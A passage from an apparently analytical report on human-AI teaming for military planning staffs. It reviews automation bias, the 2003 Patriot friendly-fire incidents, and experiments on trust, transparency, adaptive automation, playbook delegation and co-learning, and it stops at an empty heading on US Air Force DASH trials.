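Workload and time pressure make checking harder, because a busy staff may not have time to open the original reports. But they don't always make people follow the machine. The Vincennes crew were fighting Iranian gunboats when they rejected the information from Aegis. Under pressure, people seem to fall back on whatever they already expect, which may be that an attack is coming or that the machine is right. But Harbarth, Gößwein and colleagues (2024), in *(Over)Trusting AI Recommendations*, found that expecting an AI to perform well could ease people's workload without making them complacent, though the effects depended on how transparent the system was.

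### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-known military case of misplaced trust in automation is the Patriot air defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles. An operator must authorise each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study by an Army psychologist, reports that US Patriot units engaged 11 targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles. The other two were friendly aircraft, and three airmen died.

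On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew's radar showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming at them. They sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which listed eight contributory factors. The Patriot software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have, so a descending jet could match them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave its crew no warning. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft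 used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a poor picture of the airspace. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the track as the jet's path changed.

US Central Command found no negligence. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, the American Forces Press Service (2004) reported.

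Commanders then tried to give people a chance to check the system's decisions before it fired. They kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Less than two weeks later, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, making a launcher ready had the same effect as ordering it to fire. An interceptor launched in response to the false track and hit a US Navy F/A-18.

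The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found the system badly suited to that war. Designers had built its largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but the system faced nine enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Even if the software had recognised every missile and mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, four of its about 13 alarms, nearly a third, would have been false. A crew that knows only that the software is almost always right about aircraft will trust its alarms far too much.

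Hawley traces the crews' automation bias to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked, but the crews' training did not cover this. Success against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged a culture of "trusting the system without question." Training consisted of rote drills, and the Army put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

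"Automation bias" only partly describes the two shootings. In the Tornado case, the crew did check, but the query failed and they had almost nothing else to go on. Someone with better judgement might have fired too. In the F/A-18 case, the officer was trying to keep control but lost it because the order had an unexpected effect. Kahn and colleagues distinguish individual errors from those that result when an organisation instructs its people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants. Training individuals to be more sceptical will not be enough to fix the second kind.

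### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested a simplified version of the Patriot crew's task on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

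After most answers, an adviser gave a second opinion, and participants could then change their answers. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its advice was right.

Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. Because the advice was right or wrong at random, it contradicted about half of their answers, so they changed their answer in up to 46% of disagreements. They followed a human more often than an AI when the adviser was well tested, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was still being tested. Participants who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers over 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% of the time for those who had got every round right.

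The result that attracted most attention was that people with a moderate amount of experience with AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. The researchers measured experience with questions about people's knowledge, use and awareness of AI. After adjustment for other factors, people with the least experience changed their answers 20% of the time, those in the middle 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

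The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks because it counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. Participants got only 53% of the practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. Since the researchers did not assign people different amounts of experience, the study can't show that learning about AI changes how people use it. A finding in the appendix is more informative about appropriate reliance. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their AI background increased.

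### Cadets and civilians

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. When the AI's advice on the easier aircraft was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and views and knowledge of AI. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, whether the adviser was human or AI, while the civilians made almost no distinction. The second result is more encouraging because trust calibration requires people to respond to evidence about reliability.

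The paper's headline figures for following wrong advice are lower, at 3.9% and 9.0%, because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that rejection was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is doubtful because it should cover only trials in which the AI contradicted the person. The analysis includes 516 cadet trials, which is close to the total expected for all easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 trials × 4/9 ≈ 524). The "rejections" therefore probably include many trials in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct answer and the cadet kept it.

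West Point's training may explain why wrong advice misled fewer cadets, as the researchers suggest, but there are other possible explanations. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52%, and people who are guessing have more reason to accept advice. Adjusting for practice scores only partly corrects for this. The civilians also came from nine countries and took the test three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are also not yet officers. Paul Lushenko's surveys of US military personnel, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found some groups willing to trust AI in theory but conservative about how to use and oversee it. But those surveys measured attitudes, and an officer with cautious views can still accept a wrong recommendation when tired.

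### Random advice about killing

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to random advice. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, participants answered again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

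| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135, in a laboratory | 423, online |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Changed the decision to fire or withdraw when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Whether it was physically in the room made no difference. In the second experiment, a talkative, human-like robot was only slightly more persuasive than a plain machine that showed its answer in a text box (67.9% against 65.1%). Participants who kept their answer had been more confident in it than those who changed theirs, and participants were less willing to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian.

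Most participants believed the robot was better at the task than they were, so following the robot's advice was consistent with the rule of siding with the more reliable judge. Their mistake was the belief, which they had no evidence for because nobody told them which answers were right.

Their one clue was how often they disagreed with the adviser. On questions with two possible answers, a person who does better than chance will disagree half the time with an adviser who is guessing, and less often with one who is usually right. If the person is right 70% of the time and the adviser 90%, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 34% of questions. Over the 12 trials in this experiment, that is about four disagreements instead of six, a difference too small to notice. A staff that recorded how often it disagreed with a tool over several months could notice the difference, even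 without learning who had been right.

The participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting. The study shows how readily people defer when they are unsure and can't check, and the Tornado crew was in the same position.

People may still follow a machine's advice after months of working with it, even though familiarity might make them more critical. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a command-and-control simulation with either a robot adviser or a human one. The cadets then faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to sacrificing the civilians to save the soldiers. After written advice to minimise total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians,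 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had changed their choice changed it again.

The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so this was not automation bias. No group answered three times without advice, so some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked repeatedly. But after three months together, the cadets seemed to give robot advice about as much weight as human advice, even on whose lives to save. If a planning tool shows a commander the argument for one option first, it may influence a decision that the Army regards as the commander's alone.

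### Showing the agent's plans and reasoning

The remedies differ in what they put in front of the user. The US Army Research Laboratory has tested one of the best-known designs, developed by its psychologist Jessie Chen and colleagues. It sets out what an AI agent should show at three levels of transparency. The following examples imagine an agent that is routing fuel trucks to the bridge:

1. **Its state, goals and plans:** it is sending the trucks by the northern road.
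2. **Its reasoning and the constraints it considered:** the eastern road is shorter, but a culvert there can't carry a loaded tanker.
3. **What it expects to happen, and how sure it is:** the trucks should arrive by 05:40, but the last report on the northern road is nine hours old.

The levels correspond roughly to the three parts of situation awareness, applied to the agent instead of the battlefield. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory's *Army scientists improve human-agent teaming by making AI agents more transparent* (2018) summarises experiments in which people managed several unmanned vehicles with an agent's help. When the agent was more transparent, people were better at accepting its plan when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong. In related experiments with a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, transparency improved people's performance without making the work feel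 harder. The summary gives no figures.

In one of the vehicle experiments, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), the agent offered a preferred plan and an alternative for each mission. Performance and trust rose with each level of transparency, and people did not take longer to respond. However, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), also working with the Army, found that too much transparency can be harmful. Their participants guided a convoy with help from a route-planning agent that was right 66% of the time. Access to the agent's reasoning improved performance and reduced automation bias, but when the agent gave still more detail, performance fell and automation bias rose again.

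The age of the last report may be the most useful item on the three levels for a staff, because an officer can see from it what to check. A long account of how the agent weighed forty factors gives a tired reader little to act on. These agents also followed known procedures, so their displays could show the real basis of a plan, whereas a language model's explanation of its own reasoning may not.

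### Explanations that persuade

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to believe an AI. People judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law-school reasoning questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

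In terms of the inequality for team accuracy, the explanations led people to spoil fewer correct answers but also to repair fewer errors. The language model's reasons had the same two effects in the experiment by Shi and colleagues.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that explanations help only when they make the answer easier to verify. This accounts for much of the mixed evidence. For example, "The culvert on the eastern road can't carry a loaded tanker" is useful because an engineer can look up the culvert, whereas an officer could check "This route scored highest for security" only by redoing the analysis. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews the research on over-reliance and its implications for explainable AI. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this review that the most effective designs get people to engage critically with an output and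 verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or demand too much effort can make misplaced trust more likely.

### Making people think before they agree

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they see an AI's answer, for example by withholding the recommendation until they have deliberated or by showing it only on request. Holbrook and colleagues suggest trying this for decisions about the use of force. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which it reduced over-reliance on an AI that helped people plan healthy meals. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Officers in a headquarters who dislike such a feature will look for a way to switch it off.

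A *reflection machine* questions the user's decision instead of recommending one. Pim Haselager and colleagues proposed it for doctors who use decision-support systems. It might point to a test result that doesn't fit the planned treatment, or offer a counterargument. On a brigade staff, it could ask why the plan assumes a lightly defended riverbank when two of the five latest patrols reported armour there. Such questions make the officer re-examine the evidence without giving them another answer to accept. They work just as well when a person came up with the mistaken plan.

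The case for reflection machines rests mostly on this reasoning and on early prototypes. Haselager and colleagues called for research on how the machines work in use, so we can't assume that they improve accuracy. If a machine questions every decision, people will learn to click through its questions. Limiting the questions to doubtful decisions requires a way to identify those decisions, which is close to working out the right answer in the first place.

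*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a person and an AI discuss a decision point by point, whereas most systems only let the person accept or reject a recommendation as a whole. The person and the AI first give their views on each aspect of the case. They then discuss the points on which they differ, and can revise their views before the person decides. A language model handles the conversation but takes its facts and predictions from a separate model built for the task, to keep it from inventing evidence.

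The researchers tested this on graduate admissions, where participants estimated an applicant's chances. It improved both accuracy and appropriate reliance compared with an assistant that gave conventional explanations. They call the evaluation exploratory, and an admissions file has a few well-defined fields, unlike an intelligence picture. Still, the method would fit the decision matrix that staffs already use to compare plans. If the officers and the AI both score the helicopter landing as 3 for keeping the bridge intact, they can skip that score and discuss casualties, where the officers gave it a 2 and the AI a 1. Staff would need to watch for sycophancy, where the model changes a correct score because an officer objects.

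### Training on the machine's errors

Telling people that a machine makes mistakes helps a little, and the wording matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute found in three medical experiments that warnings could reduce the influence of a biased AI. Stressing how often the AI was wrong worked better than giving the same figure as its accuracy, so an officer may be more cautious if told that a system is "wrong about one route in ten" than if told it is "90% accurate." But a general warning doesn't help people identify which answers to doubt, and people in the drone experiments followed the robot even though it had warned them that it was fallible.

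Seeing an aid make errors seems to help more than being warned about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. Seeing the failures reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

General training in AI is a weaker safeguard. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave language-model advice to 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases. This group scored 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for the group whose advice had no added errors. The study had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger loss, but it didn't fully protect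 the physicians from bad advice.

After 2003, the US Army added incidents like the two shootings to Patriot training and taught crews to query the system about its classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system is not always right. But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened unit training, which in his view still fell short of what such a complex job requires. He also doubts that any amount of training can make people reliable supervisors of a nearly autonomous system, because even trained crews may lose attention when little happens, which is the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described.

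Training should use errors the tool really makes, in roughly the situations where it makes them. If instructors plant mistakes at random, officers may learn to distrust all of the tool's output equally, and so replace automation bias with unwarranted rejection. A planning staff could build its exercises from its own log of the tool's errors, such as inverted phase lines and wrong travel times, and mix in cases where the AI's surprising answer was correct.

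### Do soldiers need explanations at all?

The philosopher Wood argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (*Ethics and Information Technology*, 2024) that soldiers need predictable machines more than machines that explain themselves. The article is mainly about weapons. Explanations are useful to the engineers who design a system and work out what went wrong with it. A soldier using it in combat has no time for a full explanation, and a short one may mislead or leave out the factor that matters. Wood describes an image classifier that highlighted almost the same parts of a picture as evidence that it showed a husky and as evidence that it showed a flute.

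Wood compares AI systems to animals in combat roles, which soldiers have long worked with even though the animals can't explain themselves. Their handlers rely on experience of how they behave. Nobody can foresee everything a drone or a soldier will do in an unmapped tunnel, because nobody knows what they will meet there. A drone's handler needs to know how it will respond to the things it might meet, and learns this by training with that particular system for a long time. Wood worries that armies given explanations will skip this training because they will assume that anyone who can read an explanation can operate any system.

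The argument is strong for a crew with one minute to act. An explanation of the Tornado's classification, such as "descending fast, no reply to query," would have repeated what the crew already knew and made them more certain. Knowing from practice that returning friendly jets sometimes look like this would have helped them more.

A military staff with a day to plan has time to look up details such as a culvert, but it sees too few comparable plans, with too little feedback on how each turned out, to learn a planning tool's habits from experience. Language models make this harder because they are unpredictable. For planning, predictability may have to come from narrower tools and fixed formats, with explanations that point to something an officer can check.

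## Should the division of work stay fixed or change during an operation?

A planning tool that always does the same job is easier to learn, but a staff's needs change during an operation. On the evening before an attack on a bridge, for example, a logistics officer has time to plan each convoy and uses the tool only to check travel times. The next morning, with the attack underway and two roads blocked, the same officer may want the tool to reroute the trucks by itself and report afterwards.

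In *adaptive automation*, the system changes how much of the work it does. It might take over the routing when unanswered messages pile up. In *adaptable automation*, the person makes the change, for example by switching the tool from suggesting routes to assigning them.

### What triggers a change

The National Academies committee lists several triggers that designers can use for adaptive automation:

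- a set time, such as ten minutes of manual routing every hour to keep the officer in practice;
- a critical event, such as the start of the assault;
- a drop in the person's performance, such as slower replies;
- a physiological signal, such as a faster heartbeat;
- a model of the person that predicts overload from, say, the number of convoys on the road.

In the best military example, an event triggers the change. Some US Air Force fighters carry an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes over the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It has saved several lives, although the committee notes that it may also make pilots complacent. The system can measure the danger precisely, the right response is rarely in doubt, and there is no time to ask the pilot, but few staff decisions meet all of these conditions.

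Signals about the person are harder to read. Suppose an officer is overloaded 10% of the time, and a heart-rate monitor detects 80% of the overloaded periods but also flags 10% of the ordinary ones. In 100 periods, it would trigger 8 takeovers that the officer needs and 9 that the officer doesn't. Sauer and colleagues also found that automation triggered by poor performance sometimes left people more tired and anxious than automation that was triggered by events or that they controlled themselves.

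Kaber and Endsley found in 2004, as the committee reports, that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload, and with it people's willingness to take risks. This is a reason to adjust the two separately. A staff that has lost track of its convoys may need a lower level, such as a tool that suggests routes and leaves the choice to the officer. A staff that understands the situation but can't keep up may need the automation to run more of the time.

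### Who should decide

People who change the level of automation themselves know that the change is coming and can prepare for it. But setting the level is extra work, and the officer who most needs help may be too busy to ask for it.

In 2021, Gloria Calhoun reviewed the experiments that compared the two approaches. According to the committee, she found that adaptable automation generally led to better performance and lower workload, and that people preferred it, but she noted that there were few such studies. Sauer and colleagues similarly found that, under high stress, people who controlled the automation themselves worked more actively and were more confident than people whose automation changed by itself.

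However, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that letting people choose how transparent their automation should be did not make them use it more accurately than a fixed setting did.

A compromise is for the system to propose a change and the person to accept or reject it. Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, tried this in a flight simulator. Participants flew a Rafale fighter, struck ground targets, refuelled in the air and avoided missiles, in three modes:

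| Mode | Overall performance | Missed strikes | Workload (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 64.4% | 33.3% | 14.4 |
| Autopilot that the pilot switches on | 81.3% | 12.5% | 13.4 |
| AI that recommends taking over | 88.8% | 8.3% | 12.6 |

The AI's recommendations appear to have helped, but this was a small pilot study. The paper reports neither the number of participants nor any significance tests. Most of its averages are close to multiples of one-eighth, which suggests eight flights per mode, or perhaps four people who each flew every mode twice. If participants flew the modes in the order the paper lists, they had the most practice when they used the AI. The AI could also fly the aircraft to its next goal, which the simpler autopilot could not, so the gain may come from more automation rather than a better way of sharing control.

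In *A Cognitive Efficiency Approach to Assessing Workload-Performance Trade-Offs in Human-Autonomy Teams*, Mullins and Fiore had 28 military personnel complete ten simulated combat missions, some without a decision aid and some with one that told them when to switch tasks and allowed flexible task allocation. Participants performed better relative to their workload with the aid. But the study compared the aid with no aid, so it doesn't show that flexible allocation is better than fixed allocation.

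### Handing over control

A person who takes over from a machine needs time to catch up, as Bainbridge warned. If the routing tool has to return control to the logistics officer, a sound handover might go like this:

1. The tool warns the officer early enough for them to finish what they are doing.
2. It shows which trucks are moving, which orders it has sent and what it was about to do.
3. The officer confirms the takeover. Until then, the tool follows a safe default, such as holding the trucks at their next stop.
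4. The display shows clearly who is now in control.

A handover can fail at any of these steps. The warning may come too late for someone who has not been following the convoys, or it may interrupt a more urgent job. Without a confirmation, the officer and the tool may each leave the next truck to the other. The Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" in 2003 did not expect the system to fire in its current mode, but it did. An adaptive system can also switch back and forth so often, when the officer's workload hovers around the threshold, that the officer spends more time taking over than planning.

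The committee wanted more research on when such transitions should happen, who should start them and how to avoid sudden jumps in workload.

### Calling a play

A commander who delegates to a trusted subordinate says what to do, adds the details that matter and leaves the rest to the subordinate, rather than choosing a level of automation. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* applies this to machines through a *playbook*, a set of prepared plans like those of a sports team. When a coach calls a play, the players already know what it involves.

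Miller and colleagues built a prototype for planning the missions of unmanned combat aircraft. It works as follows:

1. The mission leader calls one of three plays, for example "Airfield Denial."
2. The system already has the outline of the play, which includes flying in, attacking and flying out. It asks for a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, which the leader marks on a map.
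3. The leader can stop there or add constraints, such as which aircraft to use, where they should fly, and whether they should approach in formation or spread out.
4. The leader presses "Finish Plan." Planning software fills in everything else, or reports that no plan fits the instructions because, say, the target is beyond the aircraft's range.
5. The leader reviews the plan and can change any part of it.

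Five selections can be enough to produce a workable plan for several aircraft. A leader who doubts that the software will plan the approach well can specify that part in detail and delegate the rest. A single level of automation for the whole mission would not allow this.

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction that people should be able to give. At the bridge, a commander sending drones to look for explosives might use all of them:

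| Instruction | Example | What the system must do |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find out by midnight whether the bridge is mined | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't |
| Plan | Search the near bank, then the far bank | Follow the plan, or report that it can't |
| Prohibition | Do not fly over the village | Avoid this, or report that it can't |
| Requirement | Photograph both ramps | Include this, or report that it can't |
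| Priorities | Finding explosives matters more than saving the drones | Choose the options that best fit |

The prototype accepted only plans and requirements. Miller and colleagues built a separate system that used priorities to divide the capacity of a battlefield communications network.

*Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (2022) describes a later system, IMPACT, in which one operator directs unmanned aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. If the operator calls a play to watch a building from the air, a software agent recommends a vehicle based on its travel time and fuel use.

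In the main early test, *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005), people played capture the flag by supervising up to eight simulated robots against an equal number of opponents. With automated plays available, people won more often and finished faster, even when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. They did best when they could switch between plays and steering the robots by hand, although this slightly increased their workload. Flexible interfaces beat restricted ones with four robots but not with eight, perhaps because people supervising eight had no attention to spare for choosing how to instruct each one.

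The National Academies committee is more positive about workload. It cites an experiment by Fern and Shively in which plays reduced workload, and 2011 work by Miller and colleagues with the same result in conditions the plays were not designed for. The second result is reassuring because an enemy will try to create such conditions. But low workload can also mean that people have stopped thinking about whether a play fits. Suppose the staff has a play for crossing a defended river and the enemy floods the far bank. The staff can still call the play easily, and the system will still fill in the details. It will report a problem only if its model of the play includes ground conditions.

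Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, expected this kind of delegation to also improve situation awareness. Fifteen years later, the committee still listed its effect on awareness as an open question, and worried that people who queue up many tasks at once would be slower to notice when one needed attention. At that time, no one had combined plays with AI based on deep learning. A language model could turn a spoken order into a play with its constraints, giving the staff a short, fixed form to check, but its designers would have to test how often it chose the wrong play.

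### Patterns for a team

A *team design pattern* describes who does what during a task, in a form that designers can reuse, whereas a playbook describes how to do the task. Schadd, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues (2022) argue that human-agent teams need such patterns because their members differ in strengths and weaknesses even more than people in a team do.

Beuker, Mioch and Neerincx (2021), in *Team Design Patterns for Participatory Development of First Response Human-Agent Teaming*, wrote three patterns for firefighters dealing with chemical accidents. An informing agent updates the firefighters on the gas cloud, an advising agent also recommends what to do, and a deciding agent acts by itself. The advising pattern can be adapted for a planning staff, though nobody has tested the following version:

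| Part of the pattern | For a staff planning to seize the bridge |
|---|---|
| Situation | A new report contradicts one of the plan's assumptions |
| What the AI does | Compares reports with the list of assumptions, works out what the change affects, suggests a response and explains it |
| What the staff does | Continues planning; the plans officer accepts or declines each suggestion |
| What it requires | An officer who understands the situation well enough to judge the suggestion, and an AI that can say what changed and why it matters |
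| Advantage | The staff learns of a failed assumption without having to search for it |
| Risks | Frequent suggestions annoy people, poor ones distract them, and the AI may be able to suggest only the responses its designers prepared |

For example, a patrol reports at two in the morning that a bridge pier is cracked. The AI points out that the plan depends on the bridge bearing a tank's weight, and that the division's tanks are due to cross six hours after the attack. It suggests asking the engineers for a new load estimate before the brigade issues its order. The plans officer agrees and sends the request. If the officer had already heard from the engineers, he or she could have declined the suggestion in a few seconds.

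Writing the pattern down lets officers object before anyone builds the software. Beuker and colleagues showed their patterns to 19 firefighters in leading roles, using an online survey with two simulated accidents. Fourteen would let the AI warn colleagues in the danger zone by itself, but 14 wanted it only to advise on alerting the public. Specialists in hazardous materials followed the AI's advice 67% of the time, compared with 87.5% for commanders and policymakers. The survey measured preferences without the pressure of a real accident, so it can't show which pattern leads to better decisions, but it suggests that using one setting for a whole headquarters would suit few of the people in it.

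Beuker and colleagues planned to add a *work agreement*, which sets out in advance what the AI must do, must not do and should preferably do for each person and decision. A brigade could agree before an operation that the AI may reroute empty trucks by itself but may only advise on rerouting trucks carrying ammunition.

### Learning to work together

In co-learning, the partners also change how they work as they gain experience of each other. *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning* (Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues, 2022) tested whether short exercises help. The 31 people in the analysis each worked with a robot to rescue earthquake victims in a simulated town. Only the robot could inspect buildings for damage and clear rubble, and only the person could treat the injured. Halfway through, a second earthquake made some inspections out of date. Participants had read that nearby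 buildings would then need another inspection, but the robot's rules did not include this, so it carried on as before.

Sixteen participants then did two exercises. They read a report on the beliefs and goals behind the robot's behaviour, and they taught it a rule about what to do after an earthquake. The other 15 went straight to a second mission. Afterwards, all 16 could correctly explain how the robot had responded to the earthquake, compared with 6 of the 15. But the exercises had no effect on how smoothly people thought they had worked with the robot, or on the team's performance.

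The robot did not learn from the participants. A researcher controlled it according to a script, and in the second mission it went straight to the affected buildings for both groups. The experiment could therefore test whether people came to understand the robot, but not whether teaching it was useful. Three of the 16 wrote an incorrect rule, which a robot that learned might have followed. An officer could similarly teach a planning tool that a road is always closed when it is only closed at night.

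van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams*, followed this up with a robot that software controlled. Some of the 45 participants came from the Netherlands Defence Academy. One group had to learn from what happened during the missions. The other also received explanations, specific assignments and prompts to reflect, such as a message from headquarters asking why the robot was standing in a doorway. It was sheltering, because it could detect earthquakes in advance.

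In the group with this help, 18 of 23 people learned to tell that an earthquake was coming, compared with 8 of 22 in the other group. That group was also hit by earthquakes less often, the only performance measure on which the two groups clearly differed, and one that depended directly on something the prompts highlighted. The group with help also reported a higher mental load (9.7 against 6.6 out of 20). The researchers think longer training might turn better understanding into better performance, which is plausible but untested.

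People can also get to know an AI before they start work. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested two ways of doing this with 60 students and faculty members in a simulated surveillance mission. Each participant flew one aircraft while an AI flew another, and together they identified targets and their weapons. One group first read a six-page description of how the AI worked, another flew a practice round with it, and a third did neither.

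Both reading and practising beforehand helped people discover a good division of work sooner. The AI's aircraft was tougher, so they sent it to identify weapons, which meant flying within range of them. But average scores were nearly the same, at 1,287 for the readers, 1,295 for those who had practised and 1,275 for the unprepared group. Many readers left all the dangerous work to the AI, which was safe but meant they missed the bonus for finishing early. People who had practised were more willing to let the AI choose its own priorities, though they reported more effort and frustration. Seven participants steered the AI so closely that they neglected their own aircraft.

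Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a written description, structured training and free experimentation, but they have not tested this combination. Their interviews suggest that a description for a planning staff should explain how the AI chooses its targets and what it does better or worse than the staff. The people interviewed wanted to know both, and most found the AI's exact formulas too complicated to use.

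### A model of military co-learning

Proposals for military use go further than these experiments. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, describe a team in which the AI's authority rises and falls as the partners learn. They simulated a planning cell that has to decide whether a cyberattack on a city's air defences would cause too much civilian harm for its military advantage. Their rule for the AI's authority (*U*) depends on the person's trust in it (*T*), the partners' shared situation awareness (*S*) and the uncertainty of the environment (*σ*):

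rate of change of *U* = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

At the start, *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, so authority grows at a rate of 0.18. Uncertainty lowers this rate by only 0.0875. If trust and awareness were equal, both would have to fall below about 0.11 before this rule reduced the AI's authority. Other parts of the model also limit authority, for example when the person is overloaded.

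In the simulation, the team kept an acceptable balance for about half an hour. Trust then collapsed faster than the controls could reduce the AI's authority, and the AI lost its authority abruptly. This is a useful warning against tying authority to trust, since people can trust a system long after conditions have changed. But no people took part, and the result follows from equations and settings that the researchers chose. They also assumed that giving the AI more authority increases the military advantage, which an experiment would have to establish.

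### How much change can people follow?

A partner that changes is harder to anticipate, as Klein and colleagues pointed out in 2004. The follow-up rescue experiment shows how easily people miss a change. Mud slowed the robot down, and the robot could learn to avoid it. When asked what route the robot would take at the end of the collaboration, 14 of 44 participants still expected it to go through the mud. People also made up explanations for what they saw. One decided that the robot was allowed to cross mud and people were not.

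Officers also find it harder to keep track of several AI systems when the systems' modes change. If three systems can each inform, advise or act, there are 27 possible combinations. A staff can cope with that if officers set the modes themselves, or if the modes change only at agreed points, such as the start of the assault. But if each system switches whenever its own sensors detect overload, officers may have to check a system's mode before they can interpret any of its messages.

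A system that switches between a few known modes is still easier to follow than one that learns during an operation, because officers can practise with each mode beforehand but not with behaviour the system has not yet learned. A staff could let its tools learn from exercises, test each new version on old cases, and then freeze it for the length of an operation. But a frozen tool will repeat a mistake that officers have already noticed, so they need a way to enter a correction by hand, such as marking a road as closed.

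Adapting to individuals has a further drawback in a headquarters that works in shifts. A tool might adapt to a day plans officer who knows the roads well by no longer showing the reasons for its routes. The night officer, who arrived last week, would then get the routes without the reasons and might not know they were missing.

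## What have military trials of AI planning aids shown?

Few of the experiments on teamwork and automation involved military staff doing their own jobs. Since April 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of trials in which they do, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In each trial, software developers work for about two weeks beside air battle managers, who direct aircraft during an operation and match them to targets. The developers build tools during the trial, and the battle managers try them in simulated combat at an unclassified site in Las Vegas.

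### Twice the problems, then 6,000 answers

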